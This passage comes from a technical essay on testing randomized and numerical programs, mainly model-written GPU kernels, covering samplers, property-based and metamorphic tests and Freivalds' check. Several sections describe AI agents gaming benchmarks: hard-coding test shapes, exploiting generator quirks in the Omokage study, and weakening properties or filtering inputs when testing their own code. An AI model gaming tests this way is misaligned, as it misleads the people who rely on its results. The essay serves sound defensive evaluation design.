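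Even if every pair of draws is independent, the draws together may not be. A program could generate 10 random bits and go through the 1,023 ways of choosing at least one of them. For each choice, it returns heads if the chosen bits contain an odd number of 1s, and tails otherwise. This gives 1,023 fair coin flips, any two of which are exactly independent. But the program has only 1,024 possible output sequences, so one typically repeats after about 40 calls. A test can also detect the dependence by counting heads, because there are exactly 512 unless all ten bits are 0.

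### Stored draws and fixed seeds

A stored table of draws from a correct sampler is harder to detect, because its frequencies vary as much as they should. Such tables were once a normal source of random numbers. Saarinen (2022) notes in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* that RAND, an American research organisation, generated one electronically in 1947. RAND published a million random digits as a book in 1955.

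Suppose a program stores a million normal draws, and each call returns 10,000 consecutive entries from a random starting point. Any single call passes tests of the distribution and of pairs of draws. To detect the stored table, the tester has to look for values that repeat between calls, which are extremely rare among correct draws at high precision. Two calls overlap about 2 per cent of the time. Twenty calls make 190 pairs of calls, so the chance that at least one pair overlaps is about 98 per cent. If the table were a thousand times larger, the tester would need about 32 times as many calls for the same chance.

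Ordinary pseudorandom generators also repeat eventually, and a test can detect a simple one long before it repeats. L'Ecuyer and Simard report this for linear congruential generators, which multiply the previous number by a constant, may add another constant, and keep the remainder after a division. If the sequence repeats after ρ numbers, even a good generator of this type starts to fail one of their tests at about 16ρ^(1/3) draws, which is about 20,000 when ρ is two billion.

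If a program always starts a good generator from the same seed, its draws look fine within a run, but every run returns the same ones. To catch this, the tester can run the program in two fresh processes with different seeds and check that the outputs differ. Repeated calls within one process would not reveal the fault, because the generator continues from where it stopped. FlashInfer-Bench can start each kernel in a new process, but Xing and colleagues made a long-lived process the default because it is faster.

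### Why no fixed set of tests is enough

A truly random sequence usually passes any reasonable set of tests, so for any fixed set, someone can find a sequence that passes and write a program that always returns it. SP 800-22, by Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) at the US standards agency NIST, describes 15 tests that testers typically run on a million bits. A sequence that passes all of them fits in a 125-kilobyte file. In its summary of the document, NIST warns that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator for a particular use, or replace cryptanalysis, the study of how to break it.

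Saarinen examined the example generators in the document's appendix and found that insecure ones pass the tests. One produces blocks of 64 bytes whose last byte repeats every 16 blocks. Another computes each bit from the previous bit and the bit 127 places back, so anyone who has seen 127 consecutive bits can calculate all the later ones. NIST (2022) decided to revise the document and to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. *Testing the Tests* reports imprecise probability constants in the document and bugs in its reference code.

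TestU01's tests are more demanding. Java's standard generator clearly failed 21 tests in the library's largest set, while generators based on the AES cipher and the SHA-1 hash function had no clear failures. Passing does not make a generator unpredictable. Saarinen points out that standard cryptographic algorithms pass the SP 800-22 tests even without a secret seed. If a program encrypts 0, 1, 2 and so on with AES under a secret random key, anyone who holds the key can calculate every draw in advance, yet an efficient test that could distinguish the results from random numbers without the key would amount to a break of AES.

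Dual EC, a generator that NIST standardized in 2006, shows how this can matter in practice. It uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. From its secret state *s*, it computes *sQ*, which supplies the output, and *sP*, which supplies the next state. Whoever chose the points could have made *P* = *dQ* for a secret number *d*. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* then gives *sP*. The output omits a few bits of *sQ*, but the holder of *d* can try all their possible values.

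*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) recounts that two Microsoft researchers publicly described this possible back door in 2007, and that the points came from the US National Security Agency. With the back door, one public output was enough to predict all the later ones. Dual EC's output was also slightly biased, so a sensitive enough statistical test could have rejected it, but the bias would not have revealed the back door. A bulletin by Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) describes NIST's formal removal of the algorithm.

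### Letting the tester supply the random numbers

Saarinen calls statistical testing a poor way to check whether a deterministic generator is implemented correctly. It is better to run the generator on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with known answers. The same approach works for samplers if the specification makes them deterministic functions of random numbers that the tester supplies. For example, the specification could require a kernel to add up the token probabilities in order and return the first token at which the total exceeds the supplied number *U*. The tester generates a fresh *U* for each row, computes the right tokens with a slow reference implementation, and compares them with the kernel's.

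The table compares this approach with the earlier checks on five hypothetical programs. The cipher in the last row starts from a different number in each process.

| Program | Fit, upper limit only | Fit, both limits | Pairs of draws and rows | Two fresh processes | Tester's random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted quantiles | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| One random number per batch | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
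| Stored table, random start | passes | passes | passes | usually passes | fails |
| Good generator, fixed seed | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Cipher, author holds the key | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |

All five fail the last check because they ignore some or all of the tester's numbers. A kernel that follows the specification has no randomness of its own, so its draws are independent and unpredictable if the numbers it receives are. The tester can also choose numbers that should produce rare values. For example, a normal sampler that never returns values beyond ±3 fails on the single input *U* = 0.9999, for which the correct output is about 3.72.

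This kind of test can also find faults that leave the distribution intact. The documentation of FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running language models, describes a bug in which callers could supply a separate seed for each row, but the kernel used the first row's seed for all of them. Each row's position also affected its random numbers, so different rows probably still received different draws, and tests of distribution and independence would probably have passed. Changing the second row's seed and checking whether its draws changed would have exposed the bug.

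Rounding complicates the comparison because a tiny error can change the token when *U* is close to the boundary between two tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in checking whether a company runs a language model as promised. Its sampler, like the kernel by Ruiz and colleagues, adds noise to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. When the company and the checker used the same seed, more than 98 per cent of the tokens matched. For the others, *DiFR* measures how far the company's token fell below the winner in the checker's own calculation. Rounding changes the winner only when two totals are nearly equal, so it produces small gaps, while a wrong seed produces large ones. For two of the three models tested, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed reliably.

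Most of these mismatches probably came from recomputing the whole model. A test that passes the same scores to the kernel and the reference should produce fewer mismatches. Even a whole model can give exact agreement if the hardware and software are the same. *EigenAI* (2026) reports bit-for-bit matches across 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU, but small differences between GPU types.

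Karvonen and colleagues also tested a check that needs no shared seed, based on the average log probability of the company's tokens. They ran a cheaper, compressed model and adjusted its temperature, which controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, until the average matched that of the promised model. The check then did little better than chance, while the shared-seed check still worked. A test of the whole distribution would be harder to fool than a test of a single average, but the experiment shows how easily someone can tune a program to match a summary statistic.

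### The cost of fixing the algorithm

The main drawback of exact comparison is that it rejects correct samplers that use their random numbers differently, as the two dice programs in the first section did. The kernel by Ruiz and colleagues uses the noise method, while FlashInfer's top-k and top-p kernels use rejection sampling, which proposes tokens until one is acceptable. A benchmark that requires one method prevents an agent from finding a faster method.

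Supplying the numbers can also slow the kernel down. The noise method needs one random number for each token in the vocabulary, so each draw from a large vocabulary can need 128,000. Reading them from memory as 32-bit numbers would take twice as long as reading the 16-bit scores. The tester can avoid this by supplying only a seed and specifying a counter-based generator, so the kernel computes each number when it needs it. In FlashInfer, a row's draws depend on its position in the batch as well as the seed, so a tester comparing two runs would also have to keep the rows in the same order.

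A compromise is to let the agent choose the algorithm but also require it to submit a slow, readable version. The tester uses a proof or large statistical tests to check once that the slow version samples correctly, then compares the fast kernel with it on fresh seeds. Someone still has to read the slow version, because an agent could put the same shortcut in both versions.

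## Property-based testing

A *property* is a statement that must hold for a program's output on every valid input. For example, a square root is never negative, and squaring it gives back the original number. Property-based testing checks properties on many automatically generated inputs, which lets the tester leave the choice of algorithm open. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for Haskell. Hypothesis is a similar library for Python.

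### Generators, properties and shrinking

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, give a basic Hypothesis test of a square-root function. In pseudocode, it looks like this:

```
repeat 100 times:
    x = a random floating-point number, 0 or larger
    r = sqrt(x)
    require r*r to match x to within one part in a billion
```

The line that produces *x* is the *generator*, and the last line is the property, with a small tolerance for rounding. If the property fails, the framework looks for a simpler input that also fails, such as a smaller number or a shorter list. This step, called *shrinking*, saves the programmer from working out which of a thousand random numbers caused the failure.

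Shrinking a failure in a randomized program only works if the failure repeats, so the tester has to reset the seed before each run. Tests of statistical properties also need a much lower significance level than usual, because every generated input is a separate test.

### When properties determine a function

The test above also accepts a program that returns −√*x*, because squaring removes the sign. Also requiring *r* ≥ 0 leaves only the right answer. Returning the wrong sign saves no time, but other gaps in a set of properties let a program skip the computation entirely.

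Softmax turns a row of *n* numbers into weights *y*ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ). Three facts about it are easy to test:

- every weight is positive,
- the weights add up to 1, and
- adding the same constant to every input leaves the weights unchanged (strictly a metamorphic relation, since it links two outputs).

A program that returns 1/*n* everywhere satisfies all three without reading its input. None of these facts fixes how the weights depend on the inputs. For any two entries, softmax also satisfies

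*y*ᵢ/*y*ⱼ = exp(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ).

Multiplying both sides by *y*ⱼ and adding up over all *i* gives Σᵢ *y*ᵢ = *y*ⱼ · Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ). The left side is 1, so

*y*ⱼ = 1/Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) = exp(*x*ⱼ)/Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ),

which is softmax. No other function has both the right ratios and the right sum. The other two properties follow from these, so the tester could drop them.

| Program | Positive | Adds up to 1 | Unchanged by a constant | Right ratios |
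|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*n* everywhere | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Softmax of 2*x* | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Softmax by blocks, divided by the number of blocks | yes | yes | yes | only within a block |
| Exponentials of *x*ᵢ minus the row's maximum, never normalised | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Softmax | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The block-wise program is the hardest of these to catch. It is a small variation on a kernel that Agarwal and colleagues found, which worked in blocks of 1,024 numbers, so that each row added up to 384. A kernel that divided each block's weights by 384 would pass the row-sum check they now use when verifying a speedup, although they write that such invariants "cannot be satisfied by accident".

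It would usually pass their other checks too. On KernelBench's random inputs, its relative Frobenius error would be about 0.009, below their limit of 0.02, and its largest error would be about 4.5 per cent of the largest correct value, just below their limit of 5 per cent. The errors are small because any 1,024 random numbers have nearly the same sum of exponentials. If the tester added 5 to every entry in the first half of each row, the ratios between the two halves would be wrong by a factor of about 150.

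A tester should list the wrong programs that a set of properties admits, and add properties until only correct programs pass. For sorting, one property that Maaz and colleagues suggest is that the output contains the same set of values as the input. Even if the output must also be in order, a program that drops duplicates passes, returning 1, 2 for the input 2, 1, 1. Adding a length check rules that out, but the wrong output 1, 2, 2 still passes. If the output must be in order and contain each value as often as the input does, only the correctly sorted list passes.

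Some problems have several correct outputs. A QR factorisation, for example, writes a square matrix *A* as the product of *Q*, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and *R*, which is zero below the diagonal. If a test checks only that *QR* = *A*, a program can pass by returning the identity matrix as *Q* and *A* itself as *R*. If the test also checks that *R* is zero below the diagonal, the program can still pass by returning *A* as *Q* and the identity as *R*. Adding the condition on *Q*'s columns leaves only correct factorisations. There are many of these, because flipping the sign of any column of *Q* and the matching row of *R* gives another one. A test that checks all three properties accepts every correct factorisation, while an entry-by-entry comparison with one reference output would reject nearly all of them.

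Checking properties that determine a function can take about as much computation as the function itself. To check the ratios between softmax outputs, the tester has to recompute all the exponentials, which is nearly a reference implementation. Comparing each entry with the largest in its row is enough, though, so the tester doesn't have to compare all pairs.

Each property also needs its own tolerance. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) proposes a language for specifying what a kernel must compute, and requires every algebraic property in a specification to state an error bound. Without one, a test can reject correct kernels. Suppose a tester adds 100 to BF16 inputs between 0 and 1 and expects the softmax to stay the same. Near 100, BF16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so rounding the sum can shift an input by 0.25 and change a correct output by roughly a quarter.

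### Inputs that the generator never produces

Even properties that determine a function cannot reveal a fault unless the generator produces an input that triggers it. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 15 correct kernels and 9 with planted errors. The generator worked from a description of each operation's dimensions, such as the rule that the width of the first matrix in a product must equal the height of the second. It chose sizes from lists that mixed ordinary and awkward values, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. The only property tested was that the output stayed close to that of a 64-bit reference. The test caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones.

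One of the planted errors shows why sizes matter. A softmax kernel loads each row into a block of fixed size, and a row shorter than the block leaves slots empty. The kernel should fill these with −∞, whose exponential is 0. The faulty version fills them with 0, whose exponential is 1, so every empty slot adds 1 to the denominator. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, each weight is 1/4 instead of 1/3.

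The faulty kernel failed 13 of 30 cases with randomly chosen sizes and 6 of 10 with awkward sizes. It failed none of the 10 cases with regular sizes, because rows of 128, 256 or 512 numbers left no slots empty. Shrinking reduced the failing input to a single row of three numbers. A check that each row adds up to 1 could have exposed the fault without a reference, but only at a size that leaves a slot empty.

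Sarkar planted these errors, copying mistakes documented in earlier work on model-written kernels, so the experiment does not measure how often any model makes them. Sarkar also reports that a conventional check at one fixed shape passed all nine faulty kernels, which is hard to believe for some of them. One computes GELU, a common activation function, without its factor of 0.5, so every output is twice the correct value, and almost any comparison should catch that. The evidence for varying the sizes comes from the few errors that depend on size.

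In a companion study, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), Sarkar compared seven ways of generating inputs on 10 faulty and 16 correct kernels, with eight cases per kernel. These are the results for four of the seven.

| Inputs | Faulty cases caught | Correct cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Awkward sizes (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
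| Extreme values, including infinities and NaN | 99% | 94% |

The extreme values caused so many false rejections because the checker rejected every output containing NaN, even where the reference also returned NaN. Comparing the positions of the NaNs in the two outputs would prevent most of these rejections.

Sarkar recommends awkward sizes as the default, but mixed sizes catch some faults more often. An attention kernel should divide its scores by √*D*, where *D* is the length of the vectors it compares. A version that omitted the division failed in half of the cases with mixed sizes but only a quarter of those with awkward sizes, probably because √*D* is close to 1 when *D* is small, and exactly 1 when *D* is 1.

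The percentages also matter less than they seem to, because a tester can run more cases. If a fault shows up in 13 of 30 cases, ten cases miss it only about 0.3 per cent of the time. But running more cases at regular sizes will never catch a fault that doesn't show up at those sizes. It matters more that every fault has some chance of appearing, which favours a mixture of sizes.

Some faults appear only when input values have a precise relation, which independent random draws almost never produce. A given pair of random FP32 numbers between 0 and 1 is equal about once in 17 million draws, so a fault that appears only when two particular entries are equal would escape most tests. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) presents Dirigo, a tool that takes one position in the output and checks whether two programs agree there for all inputs, without generating any.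 Dirigo found errors in 600 (8.6 per cent) of 6,988 model-written CUDA kernels, all of which had passed comparisons with a reference on test inputs. Models made these errors themselves, unlike the ones Sarkar planted.

### Should a test vary the shapes?

Researchers disagree about whether to test a kernel at sizes its author has not seen. Veit favors using such held-out shapes. If a kernel is supposed to multiply matrices of any size, Veit's test runs it at random sizes that the benchmark does not use and requires the same accuracy. This would expose a kernel that works only at the benchmark's sizes.

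Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep the shapes fixed in KernelBench-Verified. In one of their examples, a kernel by GPT-5.5 loops over 64 channels, with the number 64 hard-coded. Because the compiler knows the loop's length, it can unroll the loop and keep intermediate values in registers, the GPU's fastest memory. The kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Human engineers also hard-code sizes, and Zhang and colleagues argue that testing at other shapes would penalise the main technique that makes hand-written kernels fast.

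Both positions are reasonable, but they assume different specifications. A kernel that handles only 64 channels is correct unless the task is to handle any number, and KernelBench doesn't always make clear which is required. In another kernel that Zhang and colleagues accept, GPT-5.5 fixed a dimension at 128, the value in the test, although the reference program's default is 512. With 512, the kernel would silently leave out three quarters of each sum.

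A specification has to list the shapes a kernel must support and define what the kernel must do with any other shape. Veit's contract for an attention kernel allows vector lengths of 64, 128 and 256 and requires an error message for anything else, and the test tries neighbouring lengths such as 63 and 65. An agent can then specialise the kernel freely within the supported shapes. Tests at other shapes only check that the kernel returns an error, a requirement that barely slows the kernel.

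Held-out shapes do not replace varied values, because a shortcut like GPT-5.5's for ReLU applies only at the benchmark's exact shape.

A specification should also state which properties of the input values a program may rely on. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 28 models convert 30 numerical programs into GPU code. One task was to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. The generator drew the length of each link at random between 0 and 256, which gave each point about 25 links of length 0. These links connected the whole network, so every shortest distance was 0. Four models exploited this and reached 24 to 78 times the maximum speed that the researchers had calculated for the standard algorithm on that hardware.

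Another task was to solve a system of linear equations. The task description said that the matrices were strictly diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is larger in magnitude than the rest of its row combined. Five models replaced the standard factorisation with an iterative method that works quickly on such matrices but slows down or fails on others. The researchers counted this as reward hacking too, which is debatable because the models relied on a fact that the task had given them. Yet they accepted 18 programs whose scaling of numbers depended on the inputs lying between −1 and 1.

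They then changed the inputs to measured internet delays and general matrices, under a rule that inputs must resemble real use and must not guarantee that a shortcut succeeds. After they reran all the models, only one program for either task exceeded the calculated limit, by using reduced precision.

*Omokage* also provides evidence for testing beyond the usual sizes. One model read the accepted programs and reported 77 suspected bugs, and a second reproduced 56 of them by running the unmodified code on inputs that the task allowed. The researchers then failed 28 programs that had passed the original tests, half of them for wrong outputs. One of these stopped before it had filled a 2,000 × 1,501 grid. The task allowed that size, so specialisation could not excuse the failure.

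### Agents that look for bugs

Writing good properties takes time and knowledge of the code, which is one reason programmers use property-based testing less than tests with fixed examples. Maaz and colleagues used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to write them. The agent read a Python module's documentation and source code, proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests, ran them and decided whether each failure was a real bug. It produced 984 bug reports across 100 packages.

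The researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports and judged 56 per cent to be valid, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 42 to 70. They considered 32 per cent worth sending to the maintainers. The two reviewers often disagreed at first, so the results depend on judgment. The sample excluded the fifth of the reports that the model itself had scored lowest. If none of those were valid, the overall valid share would be about 45 per cent, and the cost per valid bug would rise from the paper's estimate of $9.93 to about $12.40. Reports with the model's top score were valid more often, at 18 of 21.

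One of the valid bugs was in NumPy's sampler for the Wald distribution, whose values are always positive. The agent tested whether all the draws were at least 0, and found that cancellation between large numbers produced negative draws when the mean was 100 million or more. The test needed no significance level, because a correct sampler never returns a negative draw. NumPy's maintainers acknowledged the bug and merged a patch.

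The agent's report suggested several remedies, including a more stable algorithm, but its sample code replaced any negative draw with 0. That would pass the agent's test and leave the distribution wrong. A sampler that always returned 1 would also pass. A weak property like this is still useful for finding bugs in code written in good faith, because a single failure reveals a bug, but it is a poor acceptance test when passing earns the reward.

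Properties can also reject correct code if the tester misunderstands what the code should do. The agent reported that a date library sometimes placed Easter on a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the function returned Julian calendar dates. To limit such mistakes, the agent was prompted to test only properties clearly supported by the documentation, comments or other code.

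### Who writes the properties

An agent that tests its own program can pass by choosing weak properties or narrowing the generator, even without intending to deceive. Whenever a property fails, someone has to decide whether the program or the test is at fault. Maaz and colleagues prompt their agent to refine the test after a false alarm, for instance by filtering out some inputs. This is sensible when the agent is looking for bugs in other people's code, but an agent rewarded for its own program passing could use the same step to remove the inputs on which the program fails.

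The prompt also says that a generator covering 90 per cent of the expected inputs is good enough. Someone looking for bugs loses little by missing the rest, but an optimizing agent may produce a program that fails on exactly those inputs.

Veit estimates that coding agents can do 50 to 60 per cent of the work of building tests for kernel specifications, but requires that they be different from the agents under test. Human engineers review the tolerances and the reference programs. Maaz and colleagues describe a 2025 system by He and colleagues that divides the work similarly, with one model writing the program and another deriving properties from the problem description.

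The properties may still be too weak even when the two roles are separated. Veit therefore requires every specification to come with a wrong program that passes basic checks but fails the full test. One example is a matrix product that silently switches to FP16 sums for large blocks. A tester could extend this by showing another model the properties and asking for the fastest program that satisfies them without computing the right function. Each such program would point to a missing property.

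The tester can still accept properties from the agent under test, as long as they only add to the tester's own and the agent cannot restrict the generator. An extra property can then make the agent's program fail but cannot help it pass. If several agents compete on the same task, the tester should first run each proposed property on a variety of correct programs, because an agent could otherwise propose one that only its own program satisfies.

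## Metamorphic relations, and checks with proved error bounds

The properties in the previous section mostly concern a single output. A *metamorphic relation* links a program's outputs on two or more related inputs, so a tester can use it without knowing the correct output for any of them. For example, sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* for every *x*, so a tester can run a sine program on 0.7 and on π − 0.7 and compare the two results, allowing for rounding.

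*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method as a way to get more out of tests that a program has already passed. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network, where it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. If links work in both directions, the distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*. If the shortest path from *x* to *y* passes through *v*, the distances from *x* to *v* and from *v* to *y* must add up to the distance from *x* to *y*.

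Many numerical kernels have outputs that change predictably when their inputs are scaled or reordered. For example, doubling one factor of a matrix product doubles the product. Doubling is exact in binary floating point unless numbers leave the format's range, so a kernel that always adds in the same order should return exactly twice its earlier output. Reordering the entries of a softmax row reorders the outputs in the same way, but this comparison needs a tolerance because the kernel then adds the exponentials in a different order.

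Another of the 1998 examples is a program that solves linear equations but sometimes chooses the wrong row to eliminate with. It solves one system of three equations correctly, and substituting the answer back into the equations confirms it. When the tester swaps the second and third equations, which shouldn't change the solution, the program reports that there is no solution. Substitution can't catch this failure because there is no answer to substitute, but the metamorphic relation catches it because the first run found a solution.

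### Relations for random programs

For randomized programs, a metamorphic relation links output distributions instead of single outputs. Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed this statistical form in 2007. In a companion paper that year, *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, they and their colleagues noted that software testing research had mostly dealt with deterministic programs.

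Suppose a sampler should return draws from the exponential distribution with a mean the caller chooses. Doubling draws with mean 1 should give the same distribution as draws with mean 2. The tester takes 10,000 draws with each mean, doubles the first set and applies the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At the 5 per cent level, the test rejects if the largest gap between the two empirical distribution functions is above 0.0192. A sampler that ignored the requested mean would have a gap of about 0.25 and fail.

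The tester doesn't need a formula for the distribution or a fixed seed. *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* applies the method to neural networks whose training starts from random weights, for the same reason. But the relation also holds for a sampler that draws uniformly between 0 and twice the mean, or one that always returns the mean.

### Why relations need anchors

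A program that always returns zero satisfies sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*. It also satisfies *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) and every other relation that requires a weighted sum of outputs to equal zero. A program that always returns the same number satisfies every relation that requires the output to stay the same when the input changes.

More relations don't necessarily help. For the shortest-path task, a program could build a spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects all the points without any loops. Only one path within the tree joins any two points, and the program could always return that path and its true length. The paths exist, the distances are the same in both directions, and the parts add up to the total, so the program passes every relation above. But in a ring of 100 points with links of length 1, the tree leaves out one link, and the program reports a distance of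 99 instead of 1 between the two points that this link joins.

Relations therefore need *anchors*, which are known values at chosen inputs. Requiring sin(π/2) = 1 rules out the zero program, but not a program that computes sin 5*x*, which satisfies the same relation and also gives 1 at π/2. An anchor only fixes the function at inputs that the relations connect to it, and sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* connects π/2 only to itself. Additivity connects far more inputs. If *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for all whole numbers *x* and *y*, then *f*(2) = 2*f*(1), *f*(3) = 3*f*(1) and so on, so one anchor at 1 determines the whole function.

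Shortest distances have a similarly complete set of conditions. Suppose a program returns the distance *D*(*v*) from a starting point to every point *v*, with a path of that length. The tester checks the paths, checks that the starting point has distance 0, and checks for every link from *u* to *v* that

*D*(*v*) ≤ *D*(*u*) + length of the link.

Adding these inequalities along a true shortest path shows that *D*(*v*) is at most the shortest distance. The returned path shows that *D*(*v*) is at least that distance, so the two are equal. The spanning-tree program fails this check at the missing link.

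An agent that knows the anchors can write them into its program as special cases. The tester can prevent this by choosing anchors at random and computing their values with a slow reference implementation. For the exponential sampler, a full test of the distribution at one randomly chosen mean would be enough if the relation holds between that mean and all the others.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

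Some checks have a proved error bound that holds for any output, including one chosen by an adversary. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a check for matrix products. Given *A*, *B* and a claimed product *C*, all *n* × *n*, the tester draws a vector *r* whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and accepts *C* if *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*. This takes about 3*n*² multiplications, whereas computing the product the standard way takes *n*³.

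A right product always passes. A wrong one passes with probability at most 1/2, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has some nonzero entry *D*ⱼₖ. Entry *j* of *Dr* is

*D*ⱼₖ*r*ₖ + (terms that do not involve *r*ₖ).

With the other entries of *r* fixed, changing *r*ₖ from 0 to 1 changes entry *j* of *Dr* by *D*ⱼₖ, which isn't zero, so at most one of the two values makes that entry zero. Since the two values are equally likely, *Dr* = 0 with probability at most 1/2. With *t* independent vectors, the probability that *Dr* = 0 for all of them is at most 2^(−*t*), which is below one in a million for *t* = 20.

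*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives a small example in which a fault swaps the two columns of a matrix product. *A* has rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (1, −6) and (1, 6). The correct product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), but the faulty *C* has rows (6, 5) and (6, 7). There are four possible vectors *r*.

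| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | fails |
| (0, 1) | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (11, 13) | (11, 13) | passes |

Exactly half of the vectors expose the fault, so the bound of 1/2 cannot be improved for this kind of *r*. Huang and Abraham's 1984 scheme compares the sums of rows and columns, which amounts to always using a vector of ones, and it accepts the swapped columns every time.

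Drawing the entries of *r* from more than two values lowers the bound. If there are *s* equally likely values, at most one can make the sum zero, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*s*. *Maverick* (2026), a system for delegating a language model's calculations to another computer, does the arithmetic modulo a prime, which makes *s* equal to that prime. This suits kernels that multiply integers, because their results are exact. With a 61-bit prime, the probability that one round accepts a wrong 32-bit product is less than one in a billion billion.

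On a GPU, the check takes longer than one would expect from the number of multiplications. Ten rounds on matrices of size 4,096 need about 0.7 per cent as many multiplications as the product, but Veit found that they took 8.1 per cent of the product's running time on an NVIDIA H100. The share fell to 0.48 per cent at size 32,768 and rose to 185 per cent at size 1,024, where repeating the product would be faster. These figures are for ten vectors processed together as one thin matrix. Processing them one at a time took about seven times as long at size 4,096.

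### How rounding weakens the guarantee

A correct floating-point product rarely satisfies *A*(*Br*) = *Cr* exactly, so the tester must allow a difference up to some threshold ε. The theorem then no longer covers errors below the threshold.

Ji and colleagues analyse this for a vector *r* of independent standard normal numbers. In exact arithmetic, such a vector exposes any wrong product with probability 1. With rounding, suppose that one row of *C* is wrong, and let σ be the length of that row of *D*, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared errors. The corresponding entry of *Dr* is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so it stays within the threshold with probability

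2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *z*.

| Length of the error, σ | Passes one round | Passes ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the threshold | 8% | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| Equal to the threshold | 68% | 2% |
| A fifth of the threshold | nearly always | nearly always |

Extra rounds therefore help a great deal against large errors and hardly at all against small ones.

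The threshold has to be large in low precision. The classical rounding bound is useless for sums of 4,096 terms in BF16 (see the first section). Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, instead measured how far the two sides differ for 20,000 correct BF16 products, using a vector of ones. Khosla then extrapolated from these measurements to set a threshold that should reject about one correct product in a million.

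The matrices had 4,096 rows and columns, with random entries between −1 and 1. For these inputs, the threshold is a difference of about 13 in a row's total. A typical entry of the product has a magnitude of about 21, so the check catches an error in a single entry only if the error is more than half that size. When Khosla flipped one bit in each of many correct products, the check caught 155 of 200 flips of a sign bit, 304 of 400 flips in the exponent, and none of 600 flips in the lowest bits of the significand.

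At the same threshold, a kernel that took a shortcut by setting one entry to zero would escape nearly half the time, although an entry-by-entry comparison with a reference would catch it easily. A kernel that set a whole row to zero would be caught about 99 per cent of the time, and one that left out a single term from each 4,096-term sum would be caught more than 70 per cent of the time. The check is weak against isolated errors, but an agent would save almost no time by skipping isolated entries.

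A test should accept a result only if the difference is finite and at most the threshold. Any comparison with NaN is false, so a test that rejects only if the difference is greater than the threshold will accept a kernel that returns nothing but NaN. An early version of Khosla's analysis counted infinite and undefined differences as passes, which lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points.

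More precise number formats leave much less room for error. In *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*, Turmon, Granat and colleagues studied checks of this kind for scientific software on spacecraft, where radiation can flip bits in the processor. They flipped random bits during 64-bit matrix multiplication, inversion and factorisation. Excluding flips that changed a number by less than about one part in 10¹², their best tests caught 99 per cent of the faults with no false alarms. The flips were random rather than chosen to pass the tests, so this figure measures protection against accidents, not against an optimizing agent.

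### Which tasks have a fast check

Turmon and colleagues list several tasks whose outputs satisfy a linear equation that a tester can check with one vector. The table adds the conditions that this equation does not cover.

| Task | Fast check | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product, *AB* = *C* | *A*(*Br*) = *Cr* | nothing |
| Linear equations, *Ax* = *b* | *Ax* = *b* | nothing, if the solution is unique |
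| Inverse *B* of *A* | *B*(*Ar*) = *r* | nothing |
| QR factorisation | *Q*(*Rr*) = *Ar* | *Q*'s columns perpendicular and of length 1, *R* zero below the diagonal |
| Fourier transform | a weighted sum of the outputs equals a matching weighted sum of the inputs | nothing |

The fault tests by Turmon and colleagues leave out the extra conditions for QR, so they would accept the degenerate program from the previous section, which returns the identity matrix as *Q* and *A* as *R*. A stray bit flip is very unlikely to produce that output, but an agent could easily find it. The tester can rule it out by checking that the entries of *R* below the diagonal are zero. Other shortcuts, such as returning *A* as *Q* and the identity as *R*, fail a second random check, *Q*ᵀ(*Qr*) = *r*, where *Q*ᵀ is the transpose of *Q*.

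If all the weights are 1, the check on a Fourier transform compares the sum of the *n* outputs with *n* times the first input, because the other inputs cancel. A program that returned the first input in every position would pass. Random weights avoid this problem. The tester has to run a trusted Fourier transform once to get the matching weights for the inputs, but can then use the same weights on a batch of finished outputs.

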